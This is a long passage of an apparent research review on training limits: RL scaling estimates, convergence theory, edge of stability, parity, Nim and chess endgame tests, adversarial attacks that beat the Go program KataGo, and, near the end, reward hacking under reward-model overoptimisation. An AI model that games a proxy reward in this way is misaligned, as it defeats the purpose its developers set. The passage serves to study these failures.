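It is also hard to tell early in training whether scores will level off. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta reported log-linear growth for its model Muse Spark in April 2026. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. When the researchers continued to step 350, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the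 log-linear curve, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Both curves gave good predictions of mathematics scores up to about twice the original compute, but predictions for programming and planning were less reliable.

A straight-line trend cannot continue past the maximum on a test scored out of 100 per cent. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in Craftax and in Starpilot, a simple shooting game, by using Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They had each pair of agents play the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Elo ratings have no maximum, and they rose much more regularly with compute than the average score did.

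In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points, enough for the stronger agent to win 78 per cent of comparisons. The team fitted this trend to small runs and tested it on runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The largest agent scored 81 points below the prediction, so an agent that matched the prediction would have won 61 per cent of comparisons against it. Between the two largest budgets, agents of the recommended size gained only about 123 points, so the trend may be starting to flatten.

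Progress was less regular at small compute budgets. As compute grew, a larger network did better than a smaller one, then worse, then better again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents stopped fighting enemies as they learned to enter a dungeon, which made fighting unnecessary. An agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a bigger network, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law can cover every RL environment.

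### Ord's ten-thousand-fold estimate

Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it generate more reasoning before it answers, which takes more compute each time somebody uses it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares this inference compute with RL compute, using OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models.

For the model o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take roughly 10,000 times more RL compute. This is consistent with a later chart, in which scores rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's.

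Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the benefit of 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching a step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute.

Such increases were affordable at first because RL was a tiny part of the total cost. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total compute for training by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord concluded that inexpensive growth in RL would end after compute for it had increased by another factor of 10 or 100.

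The most technical objection in the discussion under *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the web version of Ord's paper, is to his suggestion that RL scales poorly because its rewards contain so little information. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The curve would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

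Ord accepted this and pointed to a possible cause. During DeepSeek-R1's training, attempts lengthened from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, roughly in proportion to the amount of training. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. That would make the curve half as steep. His critic thought the effect was real but smaller than Ord's estimate, and guessed that matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than a million times more. He also expected the slope to improve once developers spent more on new training problems, because so far they had mostly increased compute.

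Another commenter objected that extra thinking time cannot replace RL, because the performance of a model without RL would level off however long it ran, and RL raises that level. Ord replied that this was compatible with his argument. In his view, most of the benefit of RL comes from making long chains of reasoning useful, so users still have to pay for the longer reasoning every time. The commenter expected users to pay gladly if the models could complete longer and more valuable tasks.

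Ord's 10,000-fold figure is a reasonable summary of the charts he used, but those charts cover only one company's models on one kind of mathematics test. The million-fold figure is much less certain because it comes from multiplying that ratio by estimates from other settings. Both figures also depend on the training method staying the same. Khatri and colleagues raised a ceiling by nine percentage points by changing the precision of one layer, which extrapolating from compute alone would not have predicted.

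### New abilities or old ones

A higher score after RL can mean that the model has learned to do something new, or that it now does reliably what it previously did by chance. Researchers try to tell these apart with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 5 per cent of attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

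Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. Models did better after RL when they had one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models solved more problems. Yue's team concluded that RL had mostly made existing solutions more likely, while making some rarer ones less likely. Patel finds this unsurprising, because RL can hardly reinforce a solution that the base model never produces.

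The measure has a weakness when N is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. A base model that makes many varied guesses can therefore appear to have abilities it lacks. Xumeng Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the final answer, and Cheng and colleagues report that doing so can change which model comes out ahead.

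In the 2025 paper ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues objected that most experiments had been too short. After about 2,000 steps of RL, their model solved a wider range of problems than the base model, even when both had many attempts at each problem. This was especially true in areas where the base model had been weak.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their own experiments. On most mathematics tests, RL improved the success rate on single attempts but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Training the Qwen model on mathematics raised its success rate on BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

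They also compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the attempts after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's attempts at the same question. In one case, the base model always compared every pair of positions in a list, while the trained model usually used a faster search.

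This does not prove that RL invented any strategies. If the base model uses a strategy in 5 per cent of its attempts, there is a 44 per cent chance that none of 16 attempts will use it. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems merely by changing the frequency of existing strategies. A change in the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts is therefore weak evidence that RL has added or removed a strategy.

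In practice, the difference between a new ability and a very rare one can be small. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it writes about 10 billion tokens for every success. Nobody could use such an ability, and RL on that problem alone would rarely have a success to reinforce. ProRL and BoxNet suggest that RL can make some rare successes fairly common, which helps users even if the base model already used the strategy occasionally.

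AlphaZero learned without human games to copy, which shows that RL can create abilities that were not there before. But it started in a game where even two random players produce winners and losers, and its opponent improved as it did. Hard mathematics problems provide neither an easy start nor an improving opponent. Developers have to supply a series of gradually harder problems instead, and the model must be able to solve each one some of the time when it reaches it.

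## Does training converge, and to what?

Mathematicians can prove that gradient descent gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, but for the kinds of networks people use, they can't prove that this point has the lowest possible loss. In practice, large training runs often end without coming near a zero gradient.

### What gradient descent guarantees

The basic guarantee assumes that the loss is smooth, which means that its curvature never exceeds some number β. If the step size is 1/β and the gradient has length g, the next step lowers the loss by at least g²/(2β). As long as the gradient is longer than some small number ε, every step lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2β). The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so training must find a gradient of length ε or less within

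2β × (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / ε² steps

With β = 10, a starting loss 5 above the minimum and ε = 0.01, the limit is a million steps. Halving ε raises it to four million. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no deterministic gradient-based method can beat this 1/ε² rate on every such function. The small random batches used in practice make the gradient noisy, and the worst-case number of steps then grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by sixteen. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) showed that stochastic gradient descent achieves this rate and that no method can do better.

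Training may converge to a point that is not a minimum. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) notes that the point could be a saddle or even a maximum, although adding a little noise lets gradient descent escape saddles. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, says that convergence to a stationary point is the most that theory can guarantee without further assumptions.

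Guaranteeing the global optimum is far harder. A smooth function can be almost flat everywhere except for one narrow dip, and a search can only be sure of finding the dip by looking everywhere. Trying ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10^100 evaluations. Restricting the problem to neural networks does not remove the difficulty. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that deciding whether a network of only three units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this type in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof concerns the worst case, so the problems people train networks on in practice may still be easy.

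### Very wide networks

For some networks there is a proof that gradient descent reaches the global optimum of the training loss. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, followed the network's errors on its training examples instead of its weights. After each step,

new errors ≈ (I − ηG) × old errors

Here η is the step size, I is the identity matrix, and G is a matrix showing how much a change that helps with one example affects each of the others. If each layer has enough units, G hardly changes during training. If its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is also above zero, every error shrinks steadily, and each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ/2. With ηλ = 0.01, less than 0.7 per cent of the original loss remains after 1,000 steps.

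The proof assumes a squared-error loss, smooth units, gradients computed on all the examples at once, and sufficiently different training inputs. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) makes fewer assumptions. Its proof covers random batches, other losses and the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The inputs only have to be distinct, because no network can give two different answers to the same input.

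For n training examples, the required width grows as n⁴ in the first proof and, according to Du and colleagues, as n³⁰ in the second. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so the two proofs would need about 6 × 10^18 and 10^141 units in every layer, ignoring constants and the effect of depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their numbers may not apply to practical networks, but point out that the n⁴ result depends on λ, which could be very small.

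*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reduced the required number of parameters to one that grows in proportion to the number of examples, and proved that this growth rate is the best possible apart from a logarithmic factor. Image classifiers often have that many parameters, but language models usually do not. Chinchilla, for instance, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A language model could not reach zero loss anyway, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents.

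These proofs also describe an unusual kind of learning. In the two-layer networks studied in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018), every unit's weights stay close to their random starting values. Such a network mostly recombines features it had by chance before training, whereas practical networks are useful largely because they learn new features. There is even less theory for Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves fast convergence for a single layer, given a suitable starting point.

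### A perfect fit to random labels

Networks much smaller than these theorems require can reach the optimum of their training objective, even when the training labels are meaningless. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one chosen at random from the ten classes. A picture of a frog might be labelled as a lorry, and nothing about the image could help predict its label.

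A network with 1.6 million weights still learned all 50,000 labels. The researchers had not changed its settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On new images the two versions were very different:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Both versions fitted their training labels perfectly, but only one could recognise objects better than chance. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of more than a million labels assigned at random from 1,000 classes.

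*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment undermines one traditional account of a network's success on new images, which was that the network could only fit fairly simple rules. A network with that limit would have failed to fit the random labels. The network can represent both a useful rule and a list of memorised answers, and we cannot tell from a perfect training score which one it has learned.

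### Runs that end while the loss is still falling

Language models seldom reach a perfect fit, because developers stop training while more text would still lower the loss. According to the re-fitted scaling law, training Chinchilla on ten times as much text would have lowered its loss by 0.043, but using the same compute to make both the network and the text about 3.2 times as large would have lowered it by 0.053. The best use of compute is therefore to stop training each network while its loss is still well above the lowest it could reach.

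The gradient may not be shrinking either. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured it during several long training runs. For GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, they estimated the gradient from batches of 100,000 examples to reduce noise. It barely shrank, although the model kept improving. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the gradient grew while the classifier improved. It did shrink for two other networks when they were trained with methods that suited them.

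Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains one cause of growing gradients. In a language model with 120 million parameters, the length of the gradient more than doubled towards the end of a run on 200 billion tokens. Most networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. For weights that feed into such a layer, weight decay and gradient steps tend towards a balance in which

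length of gradient / length of weights = √(2 × weight decay / step size)

Developers usually reduce the step size towards zero during a run. If they cut it by a factor of 100, the ratio at which the two forces balance rises tenfold. The actual ratio rises less, because the weights approach the new balance more slowly when the steps are small. Defazio reduced the weight decay along with the step size, which removed most of the increase and gave a lower loss.

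Some networks have no suitable stationary point to reach. Doubling the weights before a normalisation layer does not change the network's output, because the layer cancels the change. But weight decay penalises larger weights, so shrinking those weights always lowers the total loss, and its gradient is never zero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* proves this for an idealised network. Real normalisation layers include a small constant that allows stationary points, but only where the signals are tiny and the loss is so sharply curved that training with ordinary step sizes could not settle there.

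### The edge of stability

A one-weight example shows why training cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply. Let the loss be L = ½λw², a parabola with its minimum at w = 0 and curvature λ. The gradient is λw, so a step of size η gives

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ) × w

Every step multiplies w by the same number. If the curvature is 10 and w starts at 1, the result depends on the step size as follows:

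| Step size η | Multiplier 1 − 10η | w after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 0.20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 |

With a step size of 0.15, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. With a step size of 0.21, each step lands further away, and w is about 117 after 50 steps. w diverges when the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size.

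The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when gradient descent uses a fixed step size η, the sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. From then on, the loss goes up and down from step to step but continues to fall over longer periods, so training can make progress even when the step size is too large to keep the sharpness below 2/η. They saw this behavior in many kinds of networks, including a small Transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

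The oscillations reduce the sharpness, which keeps training from diverging. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes this mechanism, which Alex Damian and colleagues had worked out earlier. A loss with two weights, L = ½vw², illustrates it. The curvature in the w direction is v, and the gradient with respect to v is ½w², so large swings in w push v down. With a step size of 0.2, the limit on curvature is 10. If v starts at 10.5 and w at 1, the swings in w grow at first, but after four steps v has dropped to 9.98 and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, further learning then pushes the sharpness up again, which keeps it near the limit.

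Recent work has extended this picture to other training methods. *The Road Taken* (2026) trained a small image classifier with five methods, including Adam, a variant of which is used to train most language models. The existing formulas for the limit were off by an amount that depended on the method, and a revised formula removed most of the error. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews several competing versions of the formula and evidence that the behaviour depends on the network's width, its starting weights and whether the step size is raised gradually at the start of training. Much of the evidence comes from small networks that compute the gradient on all their data at once, so it is less certain to apply to the largest training runs.

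Gradient descent with a fixed step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/η, even if that minimum has the lowest loss.

### Smaller steps and sudden spikes

When engineers lower the step size after a long period of training, the loss often drops quickly and then levels off again. Noise explains much of this. In the one-weight example, suppose every gradient contains a random error with variance σ². The weight then never comes to rest, and its average loss settles above the minimum by

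ησ² / (2(2 − ηλ))

With σ² and λ both equal to 1, the excess is about 0.026 for a step size of 0.1 and about 0.0025 for a step size of 0.01. The step size can thus make the loss level off well above any minimum, and someone who watched only the first period might wrongly conclude that the loss could go no lower. Using very small steps from the start would reduce the excess but make early training extremely slow.

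The loss can also jump upwards. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the spikes of small networks at the edge of stability with an equation for the average path of the weights and the size of their oscillations. Spikes in large runs have other causes too. The loss spiked about 20 times during the training of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. After each spike, the engineers returned to a copy of the weights saved about 100 steps before it and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. When they trained a different saved copy on the skipped batches, the loss did not spike, so the text alone was not responsible.

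Newer remedies try to prevent spikes. One known cause is uncontrolled growth in the scores that determine how much a Transformer uses each earlier token. For its model Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI checked these scores during training and scaled down the weights that produced any score above a set limit. The company reported no spikes while training on 15.5 trillion tokens. Avoiding spikes makes a very large run more reliable, but it doesn't mean that the run found the best weights.

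### A rule that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent fails on some problems even though the data determine the answer and a simple method finds it. In the parity problem, each example is a random string of, say, 100 bits. The label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even, and the learner must find those positions.

There are 2^100 possible sets of positions. A wrong set gives the right label for a random string half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong sets. After 110 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is about 0.001. A computer can find the right set in a fraction of a second, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

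Gradient descent learns almost nothing about the correct set from the same data. Any two different sets of positions give the same label for exactly half of all strings, so moving a network towards a wrong set doesn't bring it closer to the right one. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the gradient is nearly the same whichever set is correct. For 100 bits, the part that depends on the correct set is typically around 10^−15 of the gradient's possible size. Detecting it among the random variation between examples would take roughly 10^30 strings. In their experiments, networks did no better than guessing when the strings had about 30 bits. A large network could reach zero training loss by memorising the labels of 110 strings, but it would still be guessing on new ones.

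Parity is an extreme case because finding some of the secret positions doesn't improve the predictions. Even with nine of ten correct, they are no better than random guesses. In many practical tasks, partial progress does improve the results, and developers can sometimes add feedback for it. If the training examples for parity also showed whether the count was odd or even after each position, the network could learn the task in easy stages. Code-breaking is closer to parity, since a good cipher doesn't reveal when a guessed key is nearly right.

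### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two training runs with the same data and settings can still differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, which both depend on a number called the random seed. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google examined networks that differed only in this number. Image classifiers had almost identical scores on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks that detected eye disease equally well in standard tests differed on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

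D'Amour's team called this underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training data and do equally well on the test, and the seed helps determine which one training produces. Classifiers with equal scores can still differ widely on the test itself. If two classifiers each get 90 per cent of 10,000 images right but make their mistakes on entirely different images, they disagree on 2,000. A developer who tests one network and then retrains it with a new seed cannot assume that the earlier results still apply to unusual inputs.

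Scores vary more from run to run in reinforcement learning. In 2017 Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. A reinforcement learning program learns from its own attempts, so a lucky start gives it different data than an unlucky one, and an early difference can grow.

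### When reinforcement learning collapses

Language models start RL with useful skills, which makes a lucky start less important, but their training can still break down. One cause is the mismatch in token probabilities between the program that generates attempts and the program that trains the model on them. To correct for it, the training program weights each token by

probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

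If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51, this ratio is 0.98 and the difference hardly matters. For a rare token with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, the ratio is 2. Small errors can also build up over a long attempt. If the ratio were 1.001 for each of 10,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole attempt would be about 22,000. Many errors cancel out in practice, but long attempts are still sensitive to differences that nobody would notice in a chatbot's answers.

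In RL, an error in one step affects the data for the next, because the updated model writes the next attempts. Pretraining is less vulnerable to this because a bad step does not change the training text. Success rates in RL can rise for hundreds of steps and then collapse. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some training methods became unstable beyond that. They also forced the model to finish attempts that became too long, because runaway length made training less stable.

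More precise arithmetic helps, as it did when Khatri and colleagues used it in the last layer. Penghui Qi and colleagues reported in 2025 that switching from BF16, the usual number format, to FP16, which represents fractions eight times more finely, removed most of the mismatch. Training then became much more stable. The collapses this prevented were engineering failures, so we can infer little from them about how well the model could have done on the task.

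### Does the global optimum matter?

A common reply to these results is that large networks have many solutions of about equal quality, so missing the best one matters little. Pretraining provides good evidence for this. Scaling laws can predict the loss of an expensive run, which would be impossible if each run got stuck at a random loss. In Tran and colleagues' measurements, GPT-2's downhill steps tended to lead away from the solution an earlier run had reached, yet its loss continued to fall, which suggests that there was more than one good solution. Chandramoorthy and colleagues add that some properties of a trained network, such as its typical error, can settle regardless of the starting weights, even if the weights never do.

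However, solutions of similar quality may all be far from the best. On a long parity problem, for example, training does no better than guessing, whatever the seed. RL runs that use the same recipe may level off at about the same score, while a change to the recipe raises that score for all of them. Comparing seeds can reveal an unlucky run, but finding a weakness that all the runs share requires comparing them with a different method or a known best answer.

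The reply is also about average performance, so it does not cover the differences that D'Amour's team found. A company that wants an accurate image classifier can usually ignore the global optimum. But predicting how a particular network will handle images from an unfamiliar camera requires testing that network, because neither its score nor the behaviour of the best possible network is enough to go on.

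## How close to optimal are the strongest trained systems?

Board games are useful for finding weaknesses that all training runs share, because some games have exact solutions, and in others a program can face opponents unlike any in its training.

### Chess endings with exact solutions

Computers have solved chess for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Databases called tablebases list each position's result under perfect play and the moves that achieve it. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) checks Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, against these tablebases. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead.

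The test covered 20.6 million positions with four pieces and 54,000 with three. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was good enough. The researchers compared a strong network from 2021 with a weak one that had received only 60 updates from a random start. Each network played both with and without a search of 400 simulations, or trial lines of play, per move. The totals for four pieces were:

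| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (1 in 10) | 171,936 (1 in 120) |
| Strong | 47,581 (1 in 430) | 714 (1 in 29,000) |

With search, the strong network made no mistakes in positions with three pieces. Its worst ending was king and pawn against king and pawn, where it made a mistake in about one in 11,000 positions. Longer searches corrected many of the remaining errors, but sometimes slowly. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. The network overrated the drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to settle on a winning one.

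This is very close to perfect play, but positions with four pieces are among the easiest in chess. Leela did much worse on a composed puzzle in *Chess AI* (2021), failing to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. The network gave the correct first move a probability of 7.4 per cent and a tempting capture 15.8 per cent, and the search then spent 92.5 per cent of its effort on the capture. A search guided by the network's probabilities can therefore spend most of its effort on the wrong move.

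### A simple rule that self-play misses

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning rule has been known since 1901. Write each heap's size in binary and count the 1s in every column:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
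| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If any column has an odd number of 1s, the player to move can win by making every column even. Here the only way is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, leaving two.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on a game of Nim with only 3,840 positions. In one position, its network gave a 97.4 per cent probability to taking eight counters, a losing move. After 4.2 million simulations, the search had tried the winning move about nine times.

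Performance got worse as the researchers added heaps. They measured how often the network could tell a winning position from a losing one, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the program did not recognise any of the three winning opening moves, even after more than four million simulations.

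Two control experiments indicate that the difficulty lay mainly in the odd-or-even rule, which is related to the parity problem that gradient descent fails on. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate entry for each position, the program chose the best move about twice as often in the five-heap game. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which made taking one counter at a time the best strategy, and the original network learned this within ten rounds of training.

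The experiment used a small network and modest computing power, and Zhou and Riis do not claim that an AlphaZero-style program could never master Nim. Later work suggests that adding the previous position to the input helps a great deal. On a web page called *NIM*, Riis reports that a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that sees both can learn a simpler rule. If all columns were even before the opponent's move, the columns that are now odd depend only on the one heap that changed, so the network no longer has to combine information from all the heaps.

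An additional training signal may also help. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares programs with exact solutions of two other games. In Connect Four, where the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, the standard program started near the edge, which loses against perfect play. A version with an additional training signal played Chomp, a game related to Nim, on a 10 by 11 board, and in one published game all twelve of the first player's moves were optimal. Self-play programs can therefore find long sequences of perfect moves in this kind of game, though one game is not enough to establish mastery.

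### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is far too complex to solve, so nobody can count a program's mistakes against perfect play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses by training an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's reply, but could not see the network's weights.

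When KataGo played without search, the first adversary got it to pass too early. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely. The team then trained a second adversary against the version with this rule. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

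This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against unprotected KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo already plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

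A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the same method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary soon stopped beating versions that used even a modest search. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

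Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. For each one, they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Same version, a different kind of attack | 91% | 512 |
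| More practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against new attacks | 42% | 65,536 |
| Same program, a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| A new program with a different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Training against one fixed attack was also effective and took little compute. However, the programs did not learn the general lesson that a ring of stones can be in danger. Most of the new attacks still used a ring, but varied its size or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that humans have little trouble with these variations.

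### Why self-play leaves rare positions badly learned

A program that learns from self-play trains on positions from its own games. Suppose a formation appears in one practice game in 100,000, and the network always misjudges it. Correcting the error would change the result of at most 0.001 per cent of practice games, so training does little to correct it. An opponent who knows about the weakness can create the formation in nearly every game.

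Both sides in self-play also share the same misjudgements. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe, neither side will try to capture one, and the results of the games will never reveal the mistake. Playing more games of the same kind does little to help, so AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess don't guarantee that it evaluated unusual positions correctly. Search can expose some errors, but it relies on the same network to select which moves to examine.

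Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every legal position. They illustrate the difference with a game of Nim that has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two. After that, every move removes a single counter, so the first player is certain to win. A program could become a champion by memorising that one move. It might still fail to find the best move in a position with the heap of two and 57 heaps of one, because the best move depends on whether the number of heaps of one is odd or even.

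Results with a different type of network support this explanation for Go. Earlier programs mostly used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suspected that this was why they misjudged large rings. A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they have not proved it. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so the problem may lie in the practical version, where a program mainly plays copies of itself. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but it takes more compute.

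### Optimising the wrong objective

KataGo's developers wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning, so its training objective was the right one, but it still fell short of optimal play. In many other tasks, developers cannot measure what they want, so they train on a substitute, or proxy. A system that gets closer to the optimum of the proxy may then get further from what they wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

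Chatbot developers, for example, often ask people which of two answers is better, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The chatbot then learns by RL to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues studied what happens as this training continues. They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then trained language models to score well on the proxies.

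The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy reward had improved. For RL, the curve followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The distance d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the formula gives:

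| Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | −0.32 |

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 2.7 here. At e times that distance, or about 7.4, the gain has fallen to zero, and further training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

Larger language models did better overall, but their gold reward peaked at about the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar. Making the trained system more capable therefore did not correct for a faulty proxy. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing movement away from the starting model, but this did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance.

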